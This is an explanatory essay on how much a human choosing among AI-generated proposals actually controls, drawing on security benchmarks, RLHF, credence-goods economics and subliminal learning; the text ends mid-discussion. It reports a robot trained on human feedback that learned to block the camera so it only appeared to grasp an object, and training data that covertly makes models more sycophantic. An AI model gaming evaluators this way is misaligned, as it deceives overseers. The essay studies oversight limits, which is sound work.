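# What a Human Choosing Among AI Proposals Cannot See

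## What a person's choice among AI proposals can act on

In many uses of artificial intelligence (AI), a system produces several programs, plans, designs or answers for one request, and a person chooses one. People have proposed this arrangement as a safeguard as well as a convenience, because it leaves the last step to a human. How much that step controls depends on what the person can tell about the options, since two programs can look the same on a screen and behave very differently a year later.

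The idea of this safeguard dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between AI that works as a tool and AI that works as an agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) quotes the definitions. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only writes a summary for the user, with the likely intermediate outcomes and some other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky's model for the tool was Google Maps, which shows a driver a route that the driver is free to ignore.

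Programmers can now choose among AI proposals on ordinary tasks. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a command in the code editor Cursor that sends one task to several AI models at once. Each model works in its own copy of the project, and the programmer picks the strongest result before applying any changes. OpenAI added a similar option to its coding agent, Codex. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI invites users to "pick the best approach".

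### The parts of the arrangement

The generator is the AI system that searches for options and presents them. It may be one model or, as in Cursor's command, several. The selector is the person who picks one option or rejects them all. Each option is called a proposal.

An attribute is any property of a proposal, including what would happen if it were carried out. For example, a program's length is an attribute, and if the program will leak customers' addresses next spring, that is an attribute too.

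Picking the proposal that looks best among k of them is called "best of k" (research papers usually write N or n for the number). Developers often use a reward model instead of a person to pick. A reward model has learned to predict how people would rate an output, and it gives each output a score. For a request x and proposals y₁ to yₖ, the rule is to return the yᵢ with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this as a search for high-reward outputs that needs no extra training. It also warns that if the reward model has errors, more candidates make it easier to find one that exploits those errors.

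### Approval training

Unlike best of k, approval training changes the generator. It is any training that pushes a generator towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher.

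*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training method. Developers first take a language model that can only continue a text and train it on example questions and answers until it responds to requests. Next they record which of two answers people prefer, over many pairs, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally the language model writes many answers to sample requests, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

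The second step usually rests on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b to be

1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. If two kinds of answer look the same to the raters, their votes split evenly and nothing in the data pulls the scores apart.

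OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early, small-scale example of the whole loop, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code but easy to recognise. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched two short clips and said which was closer to a backflip, the system fitted a reward function to the answers, and reinforcement learning trained the robot on that function. The system then showed the person more pairs, choosing those it was least certain about. The robot learned the backflip from around 900 answers, which took less than an hour of the person's time, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

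In the same work, a robot whose task was to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators judged a flat picture, so they could not see depth. OpenAI fixed this case by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made the distance easy to estimate.

Approval is no longer the only signal developers use. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from something a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. But for qualities that nobody knows how to check automatically, developers still rely on human preferences, and Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

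### Three programs that look alike

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an AI system for a program that reads customer records from an uploaded file and shows them as a list. The system offers three programs. The owner tries each on a file of 200 customers, and all three show the same correct list. The programs and the figures in the table are invented, but the faults are common ones.

| | List on the screen | Speed: a file of a million records | Security: a file that an attacker wrote | Later change: adding a phone number |
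|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Correct | 5 seconds | Attacker can run commands on the shop's server | One place to edit |
| Program B | Correct | 5 seconds | Harmless | 40 places to edit |
| Program C | Correct | 20 minutes | Harmless | One place to edit |
| Can the owner fill in this column? | Yes | No | No | No |

The owner can fill in only the first column, which doesn't distinguish the programs, and may well take A because it came first. The three "No" entries apply only to this owner on this afternoon. An experienced programmer with a few hours to spare could fill in most of the table, and with a bigger test file the owner could at least compare the programs' speed.

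Software engineers have standard names for the qualities hidden from a person choosing among AI proposals. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, takes performance efficiency, security and maintainability from the international quality standard ISO/IEC 25010. The list could easily be longer. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) also scores AI-written applications on robustness and resource usage, separately from whether they work.

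Measurements support each column. In studies that Kadam collects, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human programmers' reference solutions, and 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions had style or maintainability problems. Those models are old. On thirteen current ones, Kadam found that maintainability and security improve as models become more capable, but efficiency does not.

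*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the security of code from six leading coding agents, using 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. The researchers then ran two sets of tests that the agents had not seen, one for function and one that replayed an attack. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked. The best agent produced code that both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1% of the tasks.

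One of their cases is close to the shop owner's. The task was to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives with entries in YAML, a text format for data. The model Kimi-K3 used the default YAML reader, which executes certain instructions embedded in the file. Its program passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted reader, and their programs passed every test. A user who tried the three programs on ordinary archives would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

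### The argument in four premises

What does the owner's choice add to what the generator has already done? In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) says he had tried to describe precisely what is gained, and how much, when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, without getting far. One partial answer rests on four premises.

1. A choice can depend only on what the selector perceives or hears about.
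2. A choice does not select for an attribute that makes no difference to it.
3. The value of such an attribute in the chosen proposal therefore comes from the generator.
4. The more complex the proposal, the more of what matters falls into this class.

The shop owner cannot see the security hole, so it cannot affect which proposal the owner chooses. Whether the shop ends up with a hole therefore depends on how the AI system writes code. If the proposals were for a whole payment system instead of a customer list, there would be more holes for the owner to miss.

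The first premise is close to true by definition. To refute it, someone would have to show a choice that follows an attribute when no information about that attribute reaches the selector by any route. Critics can still dispute how much the premise excludes, because "hears about" covers a lot. Cursor now has a further AI agent comment on the competing results to help the programmer pick. An owner who reads that program B is safe can take safety into account, but only as accurately as the agent reported it. Armstrong raised this problem with the tool proposal, arguing that a real plan would be a long string of steps (run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, email this politician) and that people would be judging the AI's summary of it. Commenters replied that a tool could be built so that people can read its reasoning, and that weaker AI systems could watch stronger ones for them. If that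 works well enough, the selector would hear about everything important, and the premise would still be true but no longer a worry.

A thought experiment shows what the second premise means. Suppose the hole in program A were closed and everything the owner sees stayed the same. If the owner would have made the same choice, security made no difference to it. Even if the chosen program is secure, the owner's choice was then a selection *of* a secure program, not a selection *for* security. The premise looks weaker over a series of choices. An owner whose shop suffers a break-in in March may go to a different AI company in April, and security has then begun to affect the choice. This only helps with harms that show up soon and that somebody can trace back to the program, so a slow leak that nobody notices doesn't affect the next choice.

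The word "therefore" in the third premise needs the most care. A selector's choices can affect an attribute the selector doesn't see, if that attribute is correlated with something the selector does see. Kadam reports what looks like an example with an automatic picker, which ranked programs partly by the warnings of a code-analysis tool. On two of the models, as the picker chose from more samples, the programs it chose did worse on correctness tests that it had no access to.

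The request, as well as the generator's habits, affects the qualities of a proposal that a person cannot see when choosing. Wu and colleagues reran their tasks on four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, by around 16 points for two others, and by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An owner who asks for security can therefore influence it without being able to see it in the proposals, but most of the programs still failed to be both working and secure.

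The strongest evidence against the third premise would be hidden attributes that are the same whichever generator does the work. The results of Wu and colleagues are mixed. On 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six agents wrote code that was both working and secure, and on 19 all of them did. On the other 179, about 40%, the outcome differed between agents. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so some of that difference must be luck. But a failure that all six share may still come from the generators, if similar training gave them similar blind spots. Yudkowsky would expect the generator to matter in any case, because on a hard problem no system examines every possibility. The answer a system returns therefore depends both on its goal and on which answers are "easy to invent" with its search method.

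The fourth premise is that as proposals get bigger, the selector sees a smaller part of what matters. The other three premises do not imply this trend, since they hold for a ten-line program as much as for a plan to rebuild a city. The fourth premise could be true even if the unseen part were in good order, so it does not imply that bigger proposals are worse. Wu and colleagues found no sign that they are worse for security. When the agents had to write thousands of lines instead of a single function, the share of working and secure programs held steady or rose for every model.

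The premise would fail if people had a method of checking that kept pace with the size of the proposal. If a large program came with a proof of its security that a computer could verify, for example, the owner could trust more code without reading more lines. People disagree about whether checking is generally easier than producing, and Yudkowsky gave two examples on the pessimistic side. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations. And if an AI explains why a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm for themselves even that the protein folds as the AI predicts. The second example is weaker, because a laboratory could make the protein and examine it. That takes money and time, but how much does not depend on how complicated the AI's reasoning was. The premise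 counts only complexity that matters, so it would also fail if the added complexity were mostly detail that nobody has reason to care about.

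## Kinds of attributes a selector cannot perceive

A choice can depend only on what the selector perceives or hears about. An attribute is unperceived if the selector cannot detect, when choosing, how proposals differ in it. This depends partly on the selector's inspection budget, meaning the time, skill and tools available for examining proposals. A bigger budget helps only if the selector uses it to examine something that reveals the attribute. The shop owner would have learned nothing more about the code by looking at the screen for a second afternoon.

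A selector can fail to perceive an attribute in at least six ways, and several of them can apply to the same attribute at once. The examples in the table are invented.

| Why the owner cannot tell | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It is absent from the presentation | The owner sees the list on the screen and never the code | Showing the code |
| It is in view, but the owner's attention is elsewhere | While checking names, the owner overlooks a wrong date | An instruction to check the dates |
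| Noticing it takes expertise | The owner reads the line that creates the security hole and it means nothing to them | A programmer |
| It shows only later or in rare conditions | The program slows down at a million records | Time, or a test with a million records |
| It is spread over many proposals | The AI system recommends one hosting company a little too often | Counting many recommendations |
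| The owner has no concept of it | The owner has never heard that a data file can contain commands | Somebody who brings up the idea |

### Absent from the presentation

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) open *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* by advising car owners to ask for the old part when a mechanic replaces one. Otherwise the owner gets a running car and a bill, but cannot tell whether the mechanic installed a new part.

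They then work out what a dishonest garage would do if the customer pays only if the car runs and cannot see the repair. The garage does a small repair and charges for a big one, because actually doing the big one would cost more and bring in the same money. Asking for the old part prevents this fraud, but the garage can still replace a part that was perfectly good, and will be tempted to if big repairs earn it more. The customer then knows that the mechanic replaced the part but not whether the car needed it, so evidence about one hidden attribute can leave a related one hidden.

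Missing information makes AI judges measurably less accurate. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. When the system had only the transcript, its average error against the reference scores rose from 0.55 to 1.07 points, and it defaulted to neutral scores for the visual qualities. A person who had only the transcript would lack the same information. The remedy is to show evaluators what is missing, as OpenAI did when it drew lines into the robot's scene so that they could judge depth.

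### Present but unnoticed

People often fail to notice something in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists for it, who find things in images for a living. They put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not notice it, according to the University of Utah.

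Finding a gorilla is not part of a radiologist's job, so some of the same researchers ran another test using medically important abnormalities. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to check seven chest scans for lung cancer. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and an abnormal lymph node. Two-thirds of the radiologists missed the mass and 30% missed the node. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the node. Experience did not predict which radiologists missed the abnormalities.

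*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes a similar gap in brain imaging. In scans of 60 patients with known lesions, radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21. Two radiologists who knew what form of lesion to look for found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Hults and colleagues warn that many medical studies of this kind don't isolate inattentional blindness from other causes, such as ending the search after one finding. The harm to the patient is the same, but the cause affects which remedy will work. Training and careful recruitment can help people find things they know might be there, but it's less clear whether they help with things people don't expect. Experience did seem to help in a simulated traffic stop, where 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, against 33% of experienced officers.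 Hults and colleagues suggest adding another reviewer with different expectations. For the shop, that could be somebody who reads the program only for security, not to check whether the list is right.

### Noticeable only with expertise

A selector can also look in the right place, pay attention, and still not understand what is there. In radiology, *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* distinguishes findings that the reader detected but misinterpreted from those the reader never detected.

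Dong and colleagues found an example in a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage, but twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. All of them had degrees and teaching experience, but their expertise was in teaching rather than cell biology, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation. The AI system caught the mistake.

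Economists have studied markets in which buyers are in this position. Phillip Nelson (1970) classified goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying them, and they learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, of which repairs are a typical example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, the car runs just as it would have after the adjustment, so the customer may never find out that the replacement was unnecessary.

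Economists define a credence good in two slightly different ways. Some define it as a good where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and others as a good whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. A security hole can fit both definitions. The shop owner doesn't know what protection the shop needs, and a year without a visible break-in wouldn't prove that the program was safe. The program's speed is more like the wine. An owner who has waited 20 minutes for a list knows the program is slow and can choose differently next time.

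Expertise may change what people end up with. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The comparison is suggestive at best, because physicians' families may differ from other families in ways besides knowledge.

The obvious answer is to hire an expert, but a customer who asks the mechanic whether the car needs a new engine is asking the person who sells engines. The shop owner is in much the same position when asking the AI system that wrote a program whether the program is safe. Societies have found partial solutions, such as stopping doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show, in a mathematical model, that prices alone can keep experts honest under three conditions:

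- The customers are alike.
- It is costly to have one expert diagnose the problem and another fix it.
- Customers can verify which treatment they received, or the law holds the expert liable for an inadequate one.

Under those conditions, customers get good treatment without being able to recognise it. This is consistent with the premise, since their choices still depend only on what they can see, mostly prices. The effect of those prices on the seller protects them.

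### Visible only later or in rare conditions

The owner needed no expertise to notice a 20-minute wait, but had no file large enough to cause one on the afternoon of the choice. A test can sometimes create such conditions before the choice, and a warranty can make the seller pay for a problem discovered later.

Learning from experience works well for wine because a bad bottle costs little and the buyer can choose a different one next time. It works badly for something a person does once, such as moving all of a company's records to a new system. Problems can also go unnoticed for years. Hults and colleagues describe a patient who carried a 15 cm piece of catheter in their body for 12 years, even though doctors had several chances to spot it on X-rays and CT scans.

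### Spread over many proposals

Suppose an AI system has to recommend one of two equally good hosting companies, and favours one of them 60% of the time. Each recommendation is defensible. Somebody who sees ten recommendations, six of them for the favoured company, has learned almost nothing about whether the system is biased, because a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. Somebody who sees a hundred recommendations, sixty of them for that company, has reason to be suspicious, because a fair coin gives sixty or more heads in a hundred tosses only about 3% of the time.

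Doctors' decisions can show the same kind of pattern. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999), who found that the frequency of caesarean births responds to how much more insurers pay for them than for normal births, a relationship no mother could detect from her own delivery.

A stranger case comes from machine learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that shows people no sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

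1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a "student", which was a copy of the same original model, on these answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions and 100 answers to each.

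When a student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best run with the model's standard instructions. A person choosing between this dataset and one from an ordinary model would have seen only numbers in both.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. They then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference in the small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So for Pythia, much of the trait was in the frequencies, which nobody can see from a single list. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply weakened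 the effect in a larger model, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

Cloud and colleagues tied the effect to a shared base model, where teacher and student start from the same weights. They showed mathematically that, under suitable conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the teacher's direction. They also found no transfer between models with independent starting points. Tang and colleagues tested this condition on Pythia, counting a success when a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. With a shared base model, 97% of students succeeded, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base model therefore makes the effect far stronger when students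 learn from numbers, but it isn't necessary. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, a shared base gave no consistent advantage.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a frozen model, and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. But Tang and colleagues got the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the wolf preference fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the student's standard instructions before questioning it. A tester who left those instructions out would have seen an almost ordinary model.

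Reading the data is not the way to find the trait, but there is another. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that the teacher's numbers are slightly more probable under the teacher's secret instruction than under any other. For a candidate instruction s and the true one s*, the average loss on the data is

constant + KL(p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s))

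where KL measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are and is zero only when they match. Finding the instruction that best fits the data should therefore recover something close to the original. Their method, SALVE, first fits the data with a string of free-floating vectors in place of an instruction. It then has the model put those vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that fit best. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that saw examples of the data, along with scores for its earlier guesses, named it in none.

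The same researchers also tested more realistic training data, pairs of answers in which people or models had preferred one. They used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to pick 25,000 pairs out of 740,000. The pairs looked unrelated to flattery, yet all five models trained on them became more inclined to agree with users. A person vetting the pairs one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them. SALVE usually found the trait here too, but not in every model.

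### No concept of the attribute

In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it, such as lists of numbers. Before this was known, a developer who wanted to keep a trait out of a model could delete every mention of it from the data and feel safe, because it would have seemed absurd to suspect the numbers.

Economists call this unawareness and distinguish it from uncertainty. In the simplest definition, a person is unaware of something if they don't know it and don't know that they don't know it. An uncertain shop owner might put the chance of a security hole at 5% and compare the likely damage with the price of an inspection. An owner who is unaware that such holes exist can't make that comparison. The car owner who asks for the old part is better off, because they at least know what kind of cheating to worry about.

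Many people are in between, expecting AI to make mistakes but not knowing all the forms these can take. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. One of their methods is to compare an answer with other pages online, which is a reasonable way to catch a false fact but would not reveal the wolf in the numbers.

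A selector in this state can still ask an open question, such as what a specialist would worry about. A warranty also helps, since it can cover faults the buyer could never have named. But if nobody has the concept yet, there is no specialist to ask, and the attribute stays hidden until somebody discovers it.

### Perceived but not acted on

A person may notice a flaw without changing what they do. An experiment by Dong and colleagues looks like a case of this. Twelve experts independently scored 12 videos. They then saw the AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off, and used 26 of these in the analysis. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

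The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, where a catch means an agreement rating of 1 or 2. They caught more when the false score was too generous (51%) than when it was too harsh (40%), and more when it was off by four points (55%) than by two (29%). They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores, so some of the catches were probably luck. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21% of the time) than after seeing a correct score (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

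This is less damning than it sounds, because the errors were in the AI's scores and the videos were unchanged. An expert who has already given a video a 4 and then sees the AI give it a 1 for no good reason should normally keep the 4. When experts did revise a rating next to a planted error, 17% of the revisions moved towards the false score, which is more worrying.

A real case would be an owner who spots the hole in program A and picks A anyway. The owner might doubt their own judgement, think the other programs are worse, or not care about security, which is a different problem from not seeing the hole. This doesn't refute the premise, which isn't that perceiving is enough. But a high detection rate can make human choice look like a better safeguard than it is. To find out, researchers would have to record both which flaws people can point to and which proposal they then pick. Dong and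 colleagues recorded agreement and revisions, but their experts never had to choose between videos.

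## Telling attributes that are not perceived from attributes that are not valued

A shop owner who picks program A, which has a security hole, may not know about the hole or may not care about it. An attribute is unvalued if the selector can detect it but gives it no weight. Security has no effect on the choice in either case, so someone who sees only which program the owner picked cannot tell whether the owner didn't know about the hole or didn't care.

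A simple model shows why. Suppose the weight w that an attribute has in a choice is

w = a × v

where a is how much of the attribute the selector perceives, from 0 to 1, and v is how much the selector would care on perceiving all of it. If w is zero, then a or v is zero, and the choice gives no clue which.

The same problem arises when neither perception nor value is zero. *Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) compares two hypothetical markets in which a new tax reduces demand equally. Buyers in the first market notice the whole tax but respond weakly to prices (1 × 0.3). Buyers in the second respond strongly to prices but notice only 30% of the tax (0.3 × 1). An economist who measured only how demand responds to the tax would get 0.3 in both. But sellers end up paying 75% of the tax in the first market and 27% in the second. This is because sellers who lose customers cut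 their prices, which every buyer sees, and in the second market a small cut wins the customers back.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

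Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. An owner who picks program A might want security and fail to see the hole, might not care about security, or might want a break-in and pick A because it allows one.

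Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. It would be natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at every moment and is perfectly rational. Every sensible explanation also has a twin of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and plans backwards. (Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, so it depends somewhat on the programming language.)

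People still regularly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from behaviour alone. Any method for separating what a selector cannot see from what a selector does not care about must therefore add such an assumption.

### Ignoring an attribute or caring a little

Economists and transport researchers have encountered this problem in choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical options and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute influenced their choices. Many people seem to ignore some attributes entirely, a behavior called attribute non-attendance.

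Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, asked 368 British commuters to make ten choices, each among three trips that differed in fare, travel time, crowding and delays. The usual model sorts people into two groups for each attribute, one that gives it no weight and one that gives it a single fixed weight. With that model, an estimated 44% of the commuters ignored the fare. When Hess and colleagues let the weight vary from person to person within the second group, the estimated share fell to zero. The first model had grouped people who cared a little about the fare with people who didn't consider it at all. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, the same change reduced the share from 39% to 16%.

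*Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) found an even larger change. Among 202 community health workers who chose between jobs, the share that seemed to ignore salary fell from 100% to 0% under the more flexible model. For workload it fell only from 83% to 68%, so some people probably do ignore attributes.

The flexible models separate a small weight from no weight, but they cannot show why a weight is zero, because they too estimate only the product of perceiving and caring. Weights can also mislead. In the Ethiopian results, health workers appeared to prefer a below-average salary to an average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that people reading quickly saw "20%" on a card that said "20% below average" and took it to mean 20% above. The same choices fit workers who dislike money and workers who like money but misread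 a card. Almost everybody would choose the second explanation, but doing so relies on a normative assumption. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) openly makes a similar assumption. Its estimate that about 23% of people are insensitive to waiting times is proof of non-attendance only if nobody enjoys waiting.

Researchers can also ask people which attributes they ignored. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) also asked why, and concluded from the answers that it is wrong to give every ignored attribute a weight of zero. *Lost in the crowd?* uses eye-tracking, which measures attention separately from choice, although people can look at an attribute without understanding it.

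### The disclosure test

A more direct method is to change what the selector perceives and see whether the choice changes:

1. Show the selector the proposals as usual and record the choice.
2. Reveal the attribute in a form the selector understands, and keep everything else the same.
3. Record the choice again, or compare it with the choices of similar people who did not get the information.

In the model, disclosure raises a to 1, so the weight goes from a × v to v. If security had no weight before and has some afterwards, the owner cares about security and had not perceived the hole. If it still has no weight afterwards, the owner doesn't care about it. The test works because it also assumes that people's choices show what they want once they have the relevant information in front of them.

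Chetty and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a Californian supermarket in early 2006. As in most American shops, the price tags left out the sales tax, here 7.375%, which was added at the till. For three weeks, the researchers added a second tag showing the price with tax to about 750 products (cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants). In an earlier check of the tags on a class of students, 18% came within 25 cents of the correct bill for two items with ordinary tags, and 75% did with the new ones.

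Weekly sales in each tagged category fell by 1.3 units on average, while sales of similar untagged products in the same shop rose by 0.84. After a small correction for changes in two other shops, the tags had reduced sales by 2.2 units from a base of 29, or 7.6%. The researchers estimated that a 1% rise in the posted price of these products reduces sales by about 1.59%. If shoppers had been ignoring the 7.375% tax completely, showing it should have cut sales by 1.59 × 7.375, or 11.7%. The observed fall was about two thirds of that, so shoppers had been giving the tax about 35% of the weight they would give an equal rise in price.

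Of 91 customers surveyed at the entrance, 75% knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer knew whether seven out of eight products were taxable. Chetty and colleagues conclude that people know the tax but don't think of it when they look at a shelf. *Salience and taxation* (2012), a short reply to their paper, disputes part of this. One in five shoppers in the survey wrongly thought that toothpaste was tax-free, and the reply calculates that correcting such mistakes explains 31% of the fall in sales. Under both explanations, shoppers cared about the money but did not perceive the full price when choosing. Telling shoppers the truth once would correct a false belief, but forgetful shoppers need the tag every time. Sales returned to their old level after the tags came down, which suggests that forgetting was the bigger problem.

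### Objections to the test

Telling the owner about an attribute might make them value it, when the aim was to find out whether they already did. An owner who is told only about a security hole may reasonably infer that security is what matters. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) raises the issue of attention for survey experiments in which only one group learns about, say, corruption. That group knows more about corruption than the others, but may also be thinking harder about it. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that 750 new shelf tags could have put shoppers off for reasons unrelated to tax.

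They responded by looking for the same effect where nobody had put up any tags. American states tax beer through an excise tax, which is included in the posted price, and a sales tax, which is added at the till. Between 1970 and 2003, an excise tax increase that raised the total price by 1% reduced beer consumption by about 0.84%, on average across the estimates. The same rise through the sales tax reduced it by 0.03%. Some of the gap arises because sales taxes also apply to many other goods, but correcting for that raises the 0.03% only to 0.05%. The beer data therefore support the shop experiment's main finding, but they suggest a much smaller response to a hidden tax than the experiment did, about 6% of the response to a visible one.

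An experimenter can also give a comparison group an equally prominent fact that shouldn't matter, or just ask people to pay attention. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* reports an experiment that used such a reminder, on facilities at livestock markets. The share of people who took every attribute into account rose from 6% to 18% after the reminder in one statistical model, but stayed below 1% in another. So a reminder might change what people consider, but the result depends on the model.

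An unchanged choice is also hard to interpret, because the owner may care about security but care more about something else. Suppose the owner would pay $500 to avoid the hole, but the safe program costs $800 more. After learning about the hole, the owner still picks the unsafe program and looks indifferent to security. Varying the price can reveal the preference. If the owner switches when the difference falls to $300, they valued security all along. Because a single yes-or-no choice can miss such a preference, the test works best between options that are otherwise nearly tied.

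A third objection is that people can only take in so much information. *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014) describes the view that people ignore attributes because surveys overload them. If that is right, an owner who receives a page about security might stop reading the page about speed. The owner's choice would then change partly because they had missed the information about speed, so the test would not have kept everything else the same.

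### The air conditioner dispute

In 2022 John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who research AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), argued at length about portable air conditioners. Wentworth thought buyers of a popular design could not perceive a serious fault in it, while Christiano thought many of them had good reasons to buy it anyway.

A portable air conditioner stands in the room and moves heat outdoors. A two-hose model draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it, and blows it out through the other. A single-hose model instead takes air from the room and blows it out of the window, so replacement air has to come in from elsewhere, and on a hot day much of it is hot. Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) argues that people feel the cold air in front of the machine and don't connect it with the hot air coming in elsewhere. The claim at issue, which is a prediction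 about a disclosure test, was that buyers would not plausibly choose a single-hose model to save the modest cost of a second hose "if they recognized the problems".

Christiano replied that the fault was smaller than Wentworth thought and that Wentworth misunderstood both what the customers wanted and what a second hose would cost them. He estimated the share of cooling that a single-hose machine loses as

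(outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside)

where each term is a temperature. The top line is the heat that comes in with each unit of replacement air, and the bottom line is the heat that leaves with each unit of exhaust. With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano's overall estimate for such a day was 25–30%, which means that two hoses would give 33–43% more cooling.

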